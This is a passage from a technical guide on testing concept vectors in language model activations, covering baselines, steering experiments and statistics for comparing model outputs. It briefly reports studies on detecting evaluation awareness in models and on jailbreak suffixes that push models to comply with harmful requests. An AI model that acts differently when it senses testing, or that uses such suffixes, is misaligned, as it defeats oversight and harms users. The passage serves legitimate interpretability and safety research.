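Random directions are the simplest baseline, and they can score well above chance. Suppose two classes of text differ by 2 standard deviations along one direction of a 4,096-dimensional space. If the activations vary equally in all directions, a typical random direction barely separates the classes, with an AUROC of about 0.51. But if half of all the variance lies along the direction where the classes differ, a typical random direction separates them by about 1.4 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.84. Activation spaces often have a few such dominant directions. A concept vector that also scored 0.84 in this second case would do no better than a typical random direction, so its score would show only that the classes differ along a high-variance direction.

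The random directions have to go through the same selection as the vector. If the researcher reports the vector's result at its best layer, they should compare it with each random direction's result at that direction's own best layer.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a vector from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the vector separated real users' prompts from those of an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models tested. A control with a random probe suggested that the separation was not a generic property of the activations.

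They then tested whether the vector's score predicted which responses would mention being tested. The highest rank correlation across all layers and models was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B, where random directions reached 0.134. In four of the six models, random directions did better than the vector. A reader who assumed that random directions would give a correlation of zero might have mistaken 0.15 for a weak but real effect.

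However, the test was unlikely to find one because the judge gave the lowest score to at least 93.9% of each model's responses, leaving little variation to predict. In the successful test, the two kinds of prompt came from different sources, and benchmark questions differ from user messages in many ways besides being tests. Heidari and colleagues have shown that the vector separates the two kinds of prompt better than random directions do, but not that it measures awareness of being evaluated.

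### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Another baseline is to shuffle the texts' labels and repeat the whole procedure. Accuracy on new texts should then be no better than guessing. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues shuffled the labels in their study of conflicting instructions, accuracy fell from as much as 0.97 to between 0.494 and 0.498. This is a good check for programming errors and for test texts that have leaked into the training data. It can't detect confounds, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the confound.

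*Control tasks* are a more demanding version. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes that identify parts of speech. Such a probe could succeed by memorizing each word's usual label, such as "verb" for "walk", without using anything the model has computed about the sentence. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorizing each word's label. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

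| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes perform equally well on the real task, but the large network could have done so by memorizing. Even the linear probe memorized a lot.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer of the language model ELMo than on the second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that probes can recognize words more easily there.

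*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorization. The objection is fair if the control task is supposed to be an equally difficult version of the real one, but it matters less if the purpose is to find out how much a probe can memorize. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared control tasks with the alternative proposed in the first paper and found that the two agreed closely on which probes to prefer in English, French and Spanish. Researchers still use the original control task design, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

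With a concept vector, the memorized features are usually topics, prompts or sources rather than words. Suppose the examples cover 100 topics. The researcher can randomly label 50 topics A and the other 50 B, build a vector for A against B, and test it on new stories about the same topics. If the AUROC is 0.80, recognizing topics is enough to get that score on this material. To keep topic recognition from inflating the score for the real contrast, the researcher can balance the topics across both sides, as in the emotion stories, or test on topics left out of the examples.

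### Predicting from metadata

A researcher who knows how the texts came about can test whether a classifier predicts the concept from that information alone. Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave a classifier only metadata, namely the type of conflict, the styles of the two instructions, and which of the two opposing demands came from the developer. It predicted which instruction the model would follow with 80% accuracy. Their best probe reached 97%, which is 47 percentage points better than guessing but only 17 points better than the metadata classifier. In two other models, the best probes reached 95.1% and 93.0%, which was 20 and 16 points better than the metadata classifier.

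Even 0.17 may be too high, because the metadata classifier could only add up separate effects. Suppose a model always writes plain prose when one instruction asks for prose and the other for JSON, a data format. The developer then wins whenever the developer asks for prose. Predicting this requires combining which conflict it is with who made which demand, but the classifier used the same weight for the direction of the demands in all 41 conflicts. A table of how often the developer wins for each combination would be a stronger baseline. The probe could have learned such combinations from the activations without detecting any process that resolves the conflict.

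### Counting words

Most studies of concept vectors lack metadata this informative, but they all have the words in their texts. Gangloff built every concept vector twice, once from activations and once from word counts, and compared the two throughout.

The 201 mathematical concepts include structures such as groups and rings, proof techniques such as induction, and individual objects such as the integers. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts for each concept. It was instructed not to name the concept, but did so in 38% of the texts.

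For the word-count version, each word or pair of neighboring words gets the weight

(1 + log n) × (1 + log((1 + N) / (1 + d)))

where n is how often it occurs in the text, N is the number of texts and d is the number of texts that contain it. Common words like "therefore" get a low weight and distinctive ones like "coset" a high one. A standard method then compresses these weights to 512 numbers per text, so that texts on the same subject are close together even if they share few words. From there on, the procedure is the same as for activations.

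As mentioned earlier, the word-count vectors picked out texts about a concept better than the activation vectors did (AUROC 0.98 against 0.72–0.79). This is partly because Gangloff took each text's activation from its last token. Averaging over all tokens raised the activation vectors' AUROC to 0.95–0.97.

To check for a signal beyond vocabulary, Gangloff sorted the texts into 20 groups with similar word-count scores and measured the separation within each group. Separation was 0.76–0.80 using the averaged activations, but 0.86 using the word counts, because the scores within a group were similar but not identical. The remaining separation in the activations could therefore still come from words.

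### Distance and direction between mathematical concepts

Vectors for mathematical concepts can be tested in a way that vectors for emotions can't, because mathematical definitions determine how the concepts are related. For example, every field is a ring, and every ring is a group under addition. Gangloff drew these relations as a graph with an arrow from each structure to the more general ones, its *ancestors*, and asked which features of the graph the vectors reproduce, partly because steering is a weak test of these vectors.

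The basic measure is a ratio:

r(c → c′) = (average score of texts about c on the vector for c′) / (average score of texts about c′ on the same vector)

The ratio is 1 if texts about fields score as high on "ring" as texts about rings do, and 0 if they score like the average text. It fell steadily with distance in the graph, so the vectors reflect how closely two concepts are related. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio averaged 0.42 for ancestors three steps away and 0.26 for those five steps away.

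The word-count vectors showed the same decline. When Gangloff removed the part of the ratios that word counts could predict, the remainder no longer fell with distance. Related structures share vocabulary, which is enough to explain the whole pattern. The model may still represent distance in some richer way, but this test gives no evidence of it.

The vectors did not reproduce the arrows. If they had, texts about fields would have scored higher on "ring" than on an unrelated structure at the same distance. The relation would also have been lopsided, since a text about fields is also about rings, but a text about rings needn't be about fields. The first two rows of the table give the share of comparisons that came out as expected, where 0.50 is chance.

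| Test | Activations | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestors above unrelated structures | 0.49–0.55 | 0.50 |
| Lopsided in the right direction | 0.54–0.59 | 0.47 |
| Probe for membership, unseen object (AUROC) | 0.85 and 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Probe for membership, unseen structure (AUROC) | 0.85 and 0.98 | 0.20 |

The intervals around the first two results are wide. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the first interval runs from 0.43 to 0.66, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

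The last two rows concern a closely related question, whether an object belongs to a structure. Gangloff trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones, such as "S₃ is an abelian group". S₃, the group of rearrangements of three things, isn't abelian because the order of two rearrangements matters. The test used near misses like this one, where the object belongs to a more general structure but not to the one named. The two figures are for a 7-billion- and a 32-billion-parameter model.

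The probe worked on structures missing from its training data, so it can't have memorized which objects belong to each. It also didn't rely on the object alone, since a version given the object but not the structure scored 0.41–0.43. On unseen structures, the word-count probe scored far below chance, which means the patterns it had learned from the other structures led to wrong predictions. Word counts can't be expected to help much here, because the words of the statement don't reveal whether S₃ is abelian.

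The models therefore represent a one-way relation that their concept vectors don't capture. Texts about S₃, which is not abelian, scored higher on the "abelian group" vector than texts about the integers, which are an abelian group. "The integers are not a field" scored about the same as "the integers are a field". Gangloff's explanation is that the vectors measure what a text is about. Texts about S₃ discuss the abelian property at length because S₃ is the standard first example of a group without it.

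The difference between discussing an emotion and expressing it is easy to overlook, because most texts about anger are also angry. A researcher can write calm texts about anger, such as a leaflet on anger management. If the leaflet scores as high as a furious letter, the vector measures anger as a topic.

A different vector was better at detecting whether an object belongs to a structure. Gangloff used questions of the form "Is x a c?", read the activation at the last token of the object's name, and subtracted the average for objects that don't belong to the structure from the average for those that do. On questions about new objects, this vector separated members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.82–0.89, compared with 0.44–0.52 for the ordinary concept vector. Both vectors are differences in means, so the ordinary vector's failure came from the choice of texts, token and comparison. However,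 even the new vector got at most two of the six hardest contrasts right when scoring ordinary texts.

### Passing one baseline and failing another

Gangloff also applied the vectors to 360 mathematics solutions written by the two models, to test whether the vectors could detect which technique a solution used. The AUROC was 0.74–0.80, well above the 0.50–0.58 from shuffled labels. For techniques that a solution used but never named, the AUROC was 0.67–0.75.

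The vectors beat shuffled labels, but word counts also reached 0.78–0.80, and 0.70–0.73 when the solution didn't name the technique, because a proof by induction still mentions a "base case" even if it never says "induction". Among problems from the same field of mathematics, the part of the vectors' scores that word counts couldn't explain was no better than guessing (0.41–0.50). The vectors' scores also rose only when the solution first mentioned a technique.

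A concept score that only matches word counts can still rank texts correctly, since sad texts, for example, contain sad words. But the activations have added nothing on those texts, and the score may fail on texts that express the concept in unfamiliar words. The comparison is therefore most useful on texts that word counts handle badly, such as the emotional vignettes without emotion words described earlier.

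### Token embeddings

The last baseline uses vectors built from averages of the model's token embeddings, which reflect the words of a text but not their order or context.

In the embedding version of Hollowell's 171 emotion vectors, the cosine between "afraid" and "scared" was already 0.960, compared with 0.987 at layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B. For "joyful" and "happy", the cosines were 0.916 and 0.977. Across all pairs of emotions, the pattern of cosines in the embedding version had a similarity (1 means identical) of 0.882 to the pattern at layer 31. This similarity hardly changed over the first twelve layers, where it averaged 0.887, and rose sharply only between layers 22 and 26, to 0.98.

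Hollowell also sorted the emotions into ten families. The families from the embeddings agreed with those from layer 31 at 0.481, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Even repeated sortings at layer 31, with different random starting points, agreed at only 0.686 on average and at 0.467 in the lowest case. Much of what looks like the model's understanding of how emotions are related is thus already present in the embeddings of its vocabulary.

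Arousal is the main exception, since its correlation with human ratings is weak in the embeddings and strong at layer 31. Recovering arousal is therefore better evidence that the language model's layers contribute something than showing that similar emotions have similar vectors, which can be explained without the layers.

This baseline is too weak if it uses only the embedding of the last token, which is usually a period and therefore the same in every text. In Gangloff's study, last-token embeddings separated the mathematical concepts with an AUROC of only 0.49–0.50, while embeddings averaged over all tokens reached 0.90–0.91. Using the lower figure would wrongly suggest that the network builds the whole distinction itself. Activations at the last token can reflect the whole text, so a researcher who reads them should still compare them with the averaged embeddings and use the higher figure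 as the floor when calculating headroom.

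## Testing the vector by steering the model

The tests so far score existing texts. A steering test adds the concept vector to the model's activations while it writes and checks whether the new text contains more of the concept. Word counts can distinguish sad texts from neutral ones as well as a concept vector can, but they can't be used to steer the model. If adding the grief vector makes answers sadder, the direction has some effect inside the model as well as distinguishing the two sets of texts.

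### How much to add

At a chosen layer, the researcher adds the same vector to the activation of every token the model generates:

added vector = α × n̄ × v / |v|

Here v / |v| is the concept vector scaled to length 1, n̄ is the average length of the model's activations at that layer, and α is the strength. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation. The typical length of activations changes with depth, so without n̄, the same α would add a vector that is much larger relative to a typical activation at some layers than at others.

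The choice of tokens for n̄ also matters. In their main test, Scherbakov and colleagues averaged over the tokens of unsteered answers. In a smaller test in seven languages, they averaged over the prompt's tokens instead, including the first one, and n̄ was 10 to 16 times as large. A strength of 0.1 in the smaller test therefore steered the model harder than 0.5 did in the main one. At 0.25 and 0.5, the only one of the 20 concept pairs to get any credit for expressing its concept was "uses first-person", and its outputs had collapsed into a repeated "I".

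To test whether steering worked, the researcher has to have the text judged alone, usually by a second language model that has no access to the activations. Scoring the activations from the steered run can't test this, because they contain the added vector, which raises the score by α × n̄ regardless of the text.

### Ratings and comparisons

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, introduced a widely used set of ratings. The judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expresses the concept (c), how relevant it is to the prompt (r) and how fluent it is (f), in three separate calls. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

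3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

or 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent, relevant answer with only a trace of the concept gets 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5, and an unreadable one gets 0 however much of the concept it expresses.

Fluency ratings can miss damage to a model's knowledge and reasoning. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose steering strengths that lowered scores by at most one percentage point on each of three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. On new questions, only 37.5% of these settings still changed the target behavior and stayed within that limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did.

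High ratings can also have causes other than the concept vector's meaning, so the test needs several comparisons:

| Comparison | Explanation it addresses |
|---|---|
| Unsteered answer to the same prompt | The answer would have expressed the concept anyway |
| The reversed vector, −v | A push of this size has the same effect in either direction |
| Several random directions of equal length | Any disturbance of the activations has this effect |
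| A vector built from shuffled labels | Any direction in which the texts vary has this effect |
| A direction that changes unrelated text equally | The concept vector is merely more disruptive |

Steering with a random direction can also change the outcome. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the outcome measure by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths. The direction under test changed the measure by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one, so the result held, but a weaker effect might not have.

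Giving a random vector the same length as the concept vector doesn't make them a perfect match either, because later layers partly cancel what the researcher adds. Scherbakov and colleagues found that the feed-forward part of one layer in Qwen3-8B cancelled about 34% of a typical random vector but only 19% of a typical concept vector. Random vectors may therefore have less effect because more of them is cancelled. The last two comparisons in the table are stricter. Raj used both, along with random directions, on seven behaviors in four models, and the real vectors clearly outperformed all three controls.

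Steering free text is also a better test than steering multiple-choice answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) corrected for the effects of five random directions and varied how the answers were labeled. The average standardized effect was 4.94 with the original labels and zero with the labels reversed. The vectors probably encoded a particular label as well as a meaning, and reversing the labels made their effects oppose each other.

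### Steering with a thousand vectors

Scherbakov and colleagues steered three models with the vectors for 1,035 of their concept pairs, leaving out one pair that had no usable prompts. Each pair had 24 prompts on its theme that favored neither side. They added each vector and its reverse at three strengths and at every layer in the middle third of the model, and rated the answers on the scale above. At the best layer and strength for each model, the average score over both directions was 1.24 out of 2 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.18 for gemma-2-9b.

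Choosing the best setting probably inflated the scores only slightly, because each average covers almost 50,000 answers. But the scores don't measure the effect of steering alone, since an unsteered answer can also score above zero. For example, when asked whether people can change their circumstances, the unsteered model wrote that hard work makes it possible, which is close to the "hardiness" side of one concept pair. The researchers therefore also calculated the improvement over the unsteered answer. When they steered Qwen toward the second concept of each pair, this improvement was largest at a strength of 0.25 and smaller at 0.5.

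Repetition explains at least part of that drop. At a strength of 0.5, 47.0% of Qwen's answers in that direction were highly repetitive, compared with 16.6% in the other. The figures for gemma were 1.9% and 0.6%. A strength that works for one model or direction can produce highly repetitive text with another.

This large test had no random directions, but the researchers included them in a separate experiment on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Each harmful request ended in a string of nonsense characters optimized for this purpose. The researchers took the five concepts whose scores the string had changed most and added each concept's vector, in the safe direction, to the last token of the prompt. The table shows the average harmfulness of the answers, from 0 to 1, at a steering strength of 0.5. The random columns average the results for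 three directions, added and subtracted.

| Model | No steering | Toward safety | Away from safety | Random, added | Random, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.549 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.363 | 0.332 | 0.263 |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.110 | 0.103 | 0.107 |

Adding random vectors lowered Qwen's score by 0.150, a third of the 0.448 reduction from the safety vectors, but lowered Llama's by only 0.008, compared with 0.139 from the safety vectors. But the sign of a random vector is arbitrary, and subtracting the same three vectors lowered Llama's score by 0.077, more than half as much as the safety vectors did. Averaged over both signs, random steering lowered the score about 30% as much as the safety vectors did in both models. The apparent difference between Qwen and Llama may therefore come from using only three random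 vectors. Gemma's score was low to begin with, and the safety vectors reduced it only slightly, while random steering didn't reduce it.

The reversed safety vectors are better evidence that the direction matters, because they raised the score slightly in Qwen and Llama, while a random vector of the same size lowered it. On 100 harmless prompts, at most 0.6% of the answers were refusals, so the safety vectors didn't work by making the models refuse everything.

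### A higher score in a text that looks the same

Gangloff got much weaker results with mathematical concepts. In one experiment, Gangloff added the vector for a concept like "ring" while the model answered simple questions, such as how many seconds are in a week. In another, the prompts were about a specific structure, and the vector represented a more general one that includes it. Gangloff then scored each finished text again by running it through the unsteered model, and a judge compared it with the unsteered version without knowing which was which.

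On texts about a related structure, the vectors worked only in a narrow range of strengths. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the score for the added concept moved in the right direction at strengths between about 0.15 and 0.55. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the range for adding a vector began at 0.36. Weaker steering had no effect, and stronger steering made the text incoherent. At very high strengths, subtracting a vector raised the concept's score by 28 to 209 standard deviations instead of lowering it, so the scores are not valid for incoherent text.

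Even within the range, the score changed more than the text did. These are the results for simple questions, where the judge's figure is how often it found the altered text more about the concept, minus how often it chose the original:

| Change to the text | Change in score, in standard deviations | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| One inserted sentence about the concept, without its name | +0.15 | +0.33 |
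| Steering at a strength of 0.55 | +0.21 | 0.00 to +0.01 |

The inserted sentences show that the judge could detect a small amount of real content. Steering raised the score more than those sentences did, yet the judge rated the steered and unsteered texts the same in 95–98% of comparisons. The model processed the steered text again without the added vector, so something in the text itself must have raised the score, but it wasn't recognizable content about the concept. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two models' outputs could arise in the same way, so there is good reason to read the texts behind any small difference in scores.

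The evidence is less clear for texts about a related structure. Adding the general concept's vector raised the frequency of the concept's name from 0.51 to 0.73 per 100 words, but the judge detected no difference. The judge also gave these texts no credit for inserted sentences that didn't use the name, so its result on them is weak evidence.

### Reading vectors and writing vectors

To explain the weak effects, Gangloff compared each concept vector, or *reading vector*, with a *writing vector*, the direction that most raises the model's score for the concept's name as an upcoming word. Gangloff estimated the writing vector by measuring how small changes at one layer affect the output, averaged over ordinary news texts.

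The reading and writing vectors are nearly perpendicular for mathematical concepts and somewhat less so for emotions. Adding a reading vector at strength α moves the activation along the writing vector by only α times their cosine. To promote the name equally, the reading vector would need 50 times the strength of the writing vector at a cosine of 0.02, and 11 times at 0.09, the average for emotions in the larger model.

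Gangloff checked this by adding each reading vector to the model's activations while it processed fixed texts, then ranking all tokens by how much their probability rose. The table gives the median rank of the concept's name, or of its first token if the name has several tokens.

| Concepts | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 46–60 | 20–40 |
| Mathematical, with everyday names such as "field" | 160–200 | 1,900–3,700 |
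| Other mathematical | 1,500–3,800 | 16,000–29,000 |

The writing vectors put the name at a median rank of 1, while random directions put it between 3,500 and 106,000. Among mathematical concepts, those with a higher cosine also tended to have a better (lower) rank, with a rank correlation of −0.75 in the smaller model and −0.85 in the larger one.

Gangloff suggests that emotional texts differ in tone, which affects almost every word, whereas a mathematical text about rings mostly continues with words like "therefore" that any proof would use. If so, a vector for a mathematical concept could accurately represent a text's topic and still have little effect on the next word. However, these vectors also did no better than word counts at detecting a concept, which is a reason to doubt them besides the steering failure.

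*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) supports the general explanation. Across 24 groups of concepts, steering worked better when the concept aligned more closely with the model's output vocabulary (rank correlation 0.86 to 0.90). But the study measured success by the probability of one particular answer word, so alignment with output words was bound to help. The result may not apply to expressing grief in a story, which doesn't depend on any single word.

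### The best detector need not steer best

Wu and colleagues tested detection and steering on the same 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. They built or trained every method on 144 examples per concept. For the steering test, they chose the steering strength that scored best on half of the prompts and reported its score on the other half, so that a lucky choice could not inflate the reported score.

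| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The first three methods were about equally good at detection, but their steering scores differed by a factor of more than five. For "asking a language model", one model rated the texts in the detection test. In the steering test, an instruction in the prompt replaced the added vector and worked far better than any vector.

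Some newer steering methods beat prompting on this benchmark, but *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that none is clearly better once a wider range of side effects counts against it.

The difference in means scored 0.239, far below the scores of 1.18 to 1.27 in the larger study, but the tasks were very different. In the benchmark, the model had to work concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge into answers to unrelated instructions, while the larger study used prompts that already concerned the theme. A confound in the benchmark's examples may also have weakened the vectors. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept, and the Gemma model being steered wrote the comparison texts, so the difference in means also includes differences between the two models' writing.

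A vector can separate texts perfectly and still steer the model the wrong way. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference-in-means vector separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000. They then added it to the activations to try to make the model decline questions about invented places, but the model made up answers more often.

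The vector may still be good at measuring whether a name is unfamiliar, because the test measured refusal, which is a response to unfamiliarity and not the same concept. The researchers also suspect that the vector partly captured how the prompts were structured, which a perfect AUROC would not have revealed. They warn against using the angle between a detecting and a controlling direction to predict whether a behavior can be steered. When measured the same way, the angles were close to chance whether or not they could steer the behavior.

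How well a vector detects a concept may still help predict how well it steers the model. Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviors whose positive and negative examples were better separated along the vector, but *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no such relationship across 50 behaviors. Both results may be right, because the studies used different methods. Braun measured the separation relative to the spread within each group and steered multiple-choice answers. The other study used the raw distance and rated how strongly answers expressed each trait.

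### What success and failure allow us to conclude

If steering increases the concept and the controls don't, the direction affects the output in a way that a random direction does not. But many directions can do this. Braun's vectors for the same behavior, built from different types of prompt, steered about equally well although some were almost perpendicular to each other. A researcher therefore can't use successful steering to decide which of them to use for measurement.

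A vector that mixes the concept with style can also pass. The flawed grief vector from earlier, (0.8, 0.6), has ornate style as its second coordinate. Adding it with a length of 2.5 moves a text by 2 toward grief and by 1.5 toward ornateness, while a clean vector of the same length moves it by 2.5 toward grief alone. A judge who rates only grief, relevance and fluency would count both as clear successes. The style component may even help the vector pass. In tests of 36 vectors, *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that traits affecting a text's overall structure and style were the most reliably steerable.

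Steering can also make a model use more words typical of the target concept. Scherbakov and colleagues counted the 20 most typical words for each target concept in Qwen's answers for 20 pairs. These words rose from 1.87% of all words without steering to 3.99% at a strength of 0.5. The increase correlated only modestly with the steering score (0.36), so typical words alone don't explain the ratings, but they may contribute.

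To detect such a mixture, the researcher can ask the judge to rate style, length and intensity as well as the concept. The researcher can also ask the judge an open question. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) asks the judge to name the most prominent concept that steering added, and checks whether the answer stays the same across prompts. Consistent answers don't guarantee that the vector is pure, because a vector that always adds both grief and ornateness would also produce them.

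If steering with a grief vector makes the answers more ornate, the vector may contain style as well as grief, or the model may tend to write about grief in ornate prose. To check, the researcher can prompt the unsteered model for sad answers and compare them with steered answers that show the same level of grief. If the prompted answers are just as ornate, the style probably comes from how the model usually writes about grief. If the steered answers are much more ornate, the vector probably contains style of its own.

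Steering can fail because the concept score is wrong, but also because the strength or layer is unsuitable, the prompt leaves no room for the concept, the judge misses subtle changes, or the direction reflects the concept without influencing what the model writes. Researchers can test the judge by inserting real sentences about the concept into the texts it rates, and test the rest of the setup by steering with a vector already known to work. If both checks succeed and the concept vector still has no effect, they shouldn't claim that it controls the concept. The vector may still measure the concept accurately, but researchers can only establish this by comparing its scores with independent ratings of the texts.

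## Comparing a model's outputs with concept scores

A vector that has passed its tests can help a researcher find out whether a new model writes angrier answers than an old one, or whether a chatbot's tone changes over a long conversation. The researcher scores two sets of outputs and compares the averages. Even with a sound vector, the averages can differ because of the prompts, the model that processes the texts, or chance.

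### Fixing the concepts and matching the prompts

The researcher should write down the concepts, the layer, the token rule and the main comparison before scoring anything. Testing all 1,036 concept pairs in *Feature Stories* on two identical models would produce about 52 significant differences by chance at the usual 5% level. If it isn't clear which concepts matter, the researcher can search for them with half of the prompts and test the best candidates on the other half.

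Both models should get the same prompts, system message and length limit. A comparison between prompts should change only one thing. Scherbakov and colleagues repeated the painkiller-dose experiment of Sofroniew and colleagues with three drugs and, as a control, varied the number of steps in a similar message about walking. Scores for a vector that responds to danger should rise with the dose but not with the steps, while scores for one that responds to large numbers should rise with both. The scores they show change with the dose and not with the steps, but they chose the vectors by subtracting the change for steps from the change for drugs. The lack of change with steps is therefore partly a result of how they chose the vectors, and new prompts would be a fairer test.

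Prompts can also differ unintentionally. In the same study, Qwen3-8B's reasoning on mathematics and science questions shifted sharply toward confidence near the end when its answer was right, but not when it was wrong. Question difficulty might explain some of this difference, since hard questions produce more wrong answers and probably more hesitant reasoning. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question would separate the effect of difficulty from that of correctness.

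A difference in scores between two sets of prompts can come from either set. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on its tests of that model, Anthropic compared emotion scores on questions about the model's own circumstances with scores on messages from distressed users, after subtracting the scores for simple factual requests from both. In most earlier models the two sets had similar scores, but in the new model sadness was clearly higher on the distressed users' messages. This could mean that the new model represented its own circumstances less negatively than earlier models did, or that it represented users' distress more negatively. A third set of prompts, made up of demanding tasks, suggested the first explanation, because joy was higher on the tasks than on the questions about the model's circumstances in the earlier models, but about equal on both in the new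 one.

### Which model reads the text

Two models have different activation spaces, so a score of 2 doesn't mean the same thing in both. To compare the models' texts, the researcher should run both sets through the same model, preferably one that wrote neither. To compare how the models process a situation, the researcher needs each model's own activations and should compare changes within each model, as Anthropic did with its factual baseline.

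The choice of which model reads the text can affect the result. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, four models read the same company reports and news sentences, none of which they had written. The table shows the accuracy gap between the best and worst models, in percentage points.

| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
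| Strongest concept vector | 4.4 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Asking the model directly | 6.6 | 3.2 | 8.6 |

The probes were tested on four times as many sentences, so their figures are steadier, and the wording around the sentences also varied. A gap of a few points between two sets of outputs could still depend on the reader, so the comparison is worth repeating with a different reader.

### With and without the original context

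When a model reads an answer after its prompt, the answer's activations also reflect the prompt. A calm reply to a furious customer may score high for anger because the customer is angry. Gangloff avoided this by re-reading the finished texts without their prompts. This is essential when the two sets of outputs come from different prompts, and useful when they come from different stages of a conversation, because later answers have more text before them.

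Scoring an output without its context can also discard real differences in meaning. For example, "There is nothing more we can do" means something different when a vet says it than when a phone company does. It is therefore best to report scores both with and without context.

Suppose answers to a sad prompt score 0.50 higher for grief than answers to a neutral prompt when read in context, but only 0.20 higher when read alone. To find out where the other 0.30 comes from, the researcher can place the neutral prompt's answers after the sad prompt. If their scores rise by 0.30, the sad prompt raises the score of whatever follows it. If the scores hardly change, the sad prompt's own answers probably express grief in a way that only makes sense in context.

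The scores also depend on which tokens the researcher measures. Anthropic reworded 90 of the questions about the model's circumstances to be more positive. The scores were more positive while the model read the reworded questions, but not at the token that opens its reply.

### From a raw gap to a reported result

The numbers in this example are invented. Models A and B each write ten replies to each of eight customer complaints, as if they were the customer's friend. A third model reads the replies without the complaints, and the researcher averages the ten anger scores for each complaint.

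The raw averages are 61 for A and 75 for B, a gap of 14. In a reference set of ordinary letters, the scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 35. Standardizing with these values gives (61 − 40) / 35 = 0.60 for A and (75 − 40) / 35 = 1.00 for B, a gap of 0.40 standard deviations.

| Complaint | Model A | Model B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late refund | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Noisy neighbor | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
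| Cancelled flight | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Lost parcel | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Broken laptop | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Unfair grade | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Parking fine | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Wrong order | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The eight differences have a standard deviation of 0.31, so the standard error of their average is 0.31 / √8 = 0.11. With eight prompts, a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors on each side of the average. The average difference is 0.40, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.66.

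The prompt is the unit of analysis here because replies to the same complaint resemble one another, and tokens in the same reply resemble one another even more. If each reply has 200 tokens, each model has 16,000 token scores. Treating these scores as independent, with a standard deviation of 2, would give an interval from 0.36 to 0.44, which is far too narrow for predicting the result for a ninth complaint. Adding complaints would help much more than generating more replies to the same eight.

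The researcher had also planned to measure four other concepts. With five tests, the chance of at least one false finding is well above 5%. Two common methods correct for this. *Holm's method* limits the chance of any false finding. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which is more practical with hundreds of concepts. Both sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with its own limit.

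| Concept | Gap | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.55 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Anger | 0.40 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Fear | 0.20 | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Sadness | 0.12 | 0.200 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Joy | −0.04 | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Urgency and anger pass under both methods. Fear would also have counted as a finding without the correction. If B's replies are also terser, the researcher should repeat the calculation with a regression on style.

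The report should state that B's replies to eight complaints scored 0.40 reference standard deviations higher for anger than A's (95% interval 0.14 to 0.66). It should also name the reader, note that the reader was not given the prompts, and include the gap for urgency, which was larger.

### A question that moves the score

Researchers sometimes ask a language model to rate its own state with a number. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared such ratings with concept scores in eight models from three families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played the user in 100 ten-turn conversations with each of them. The conversations covered the same 100 topics for every model, from sourdough baking to a rejected job application.

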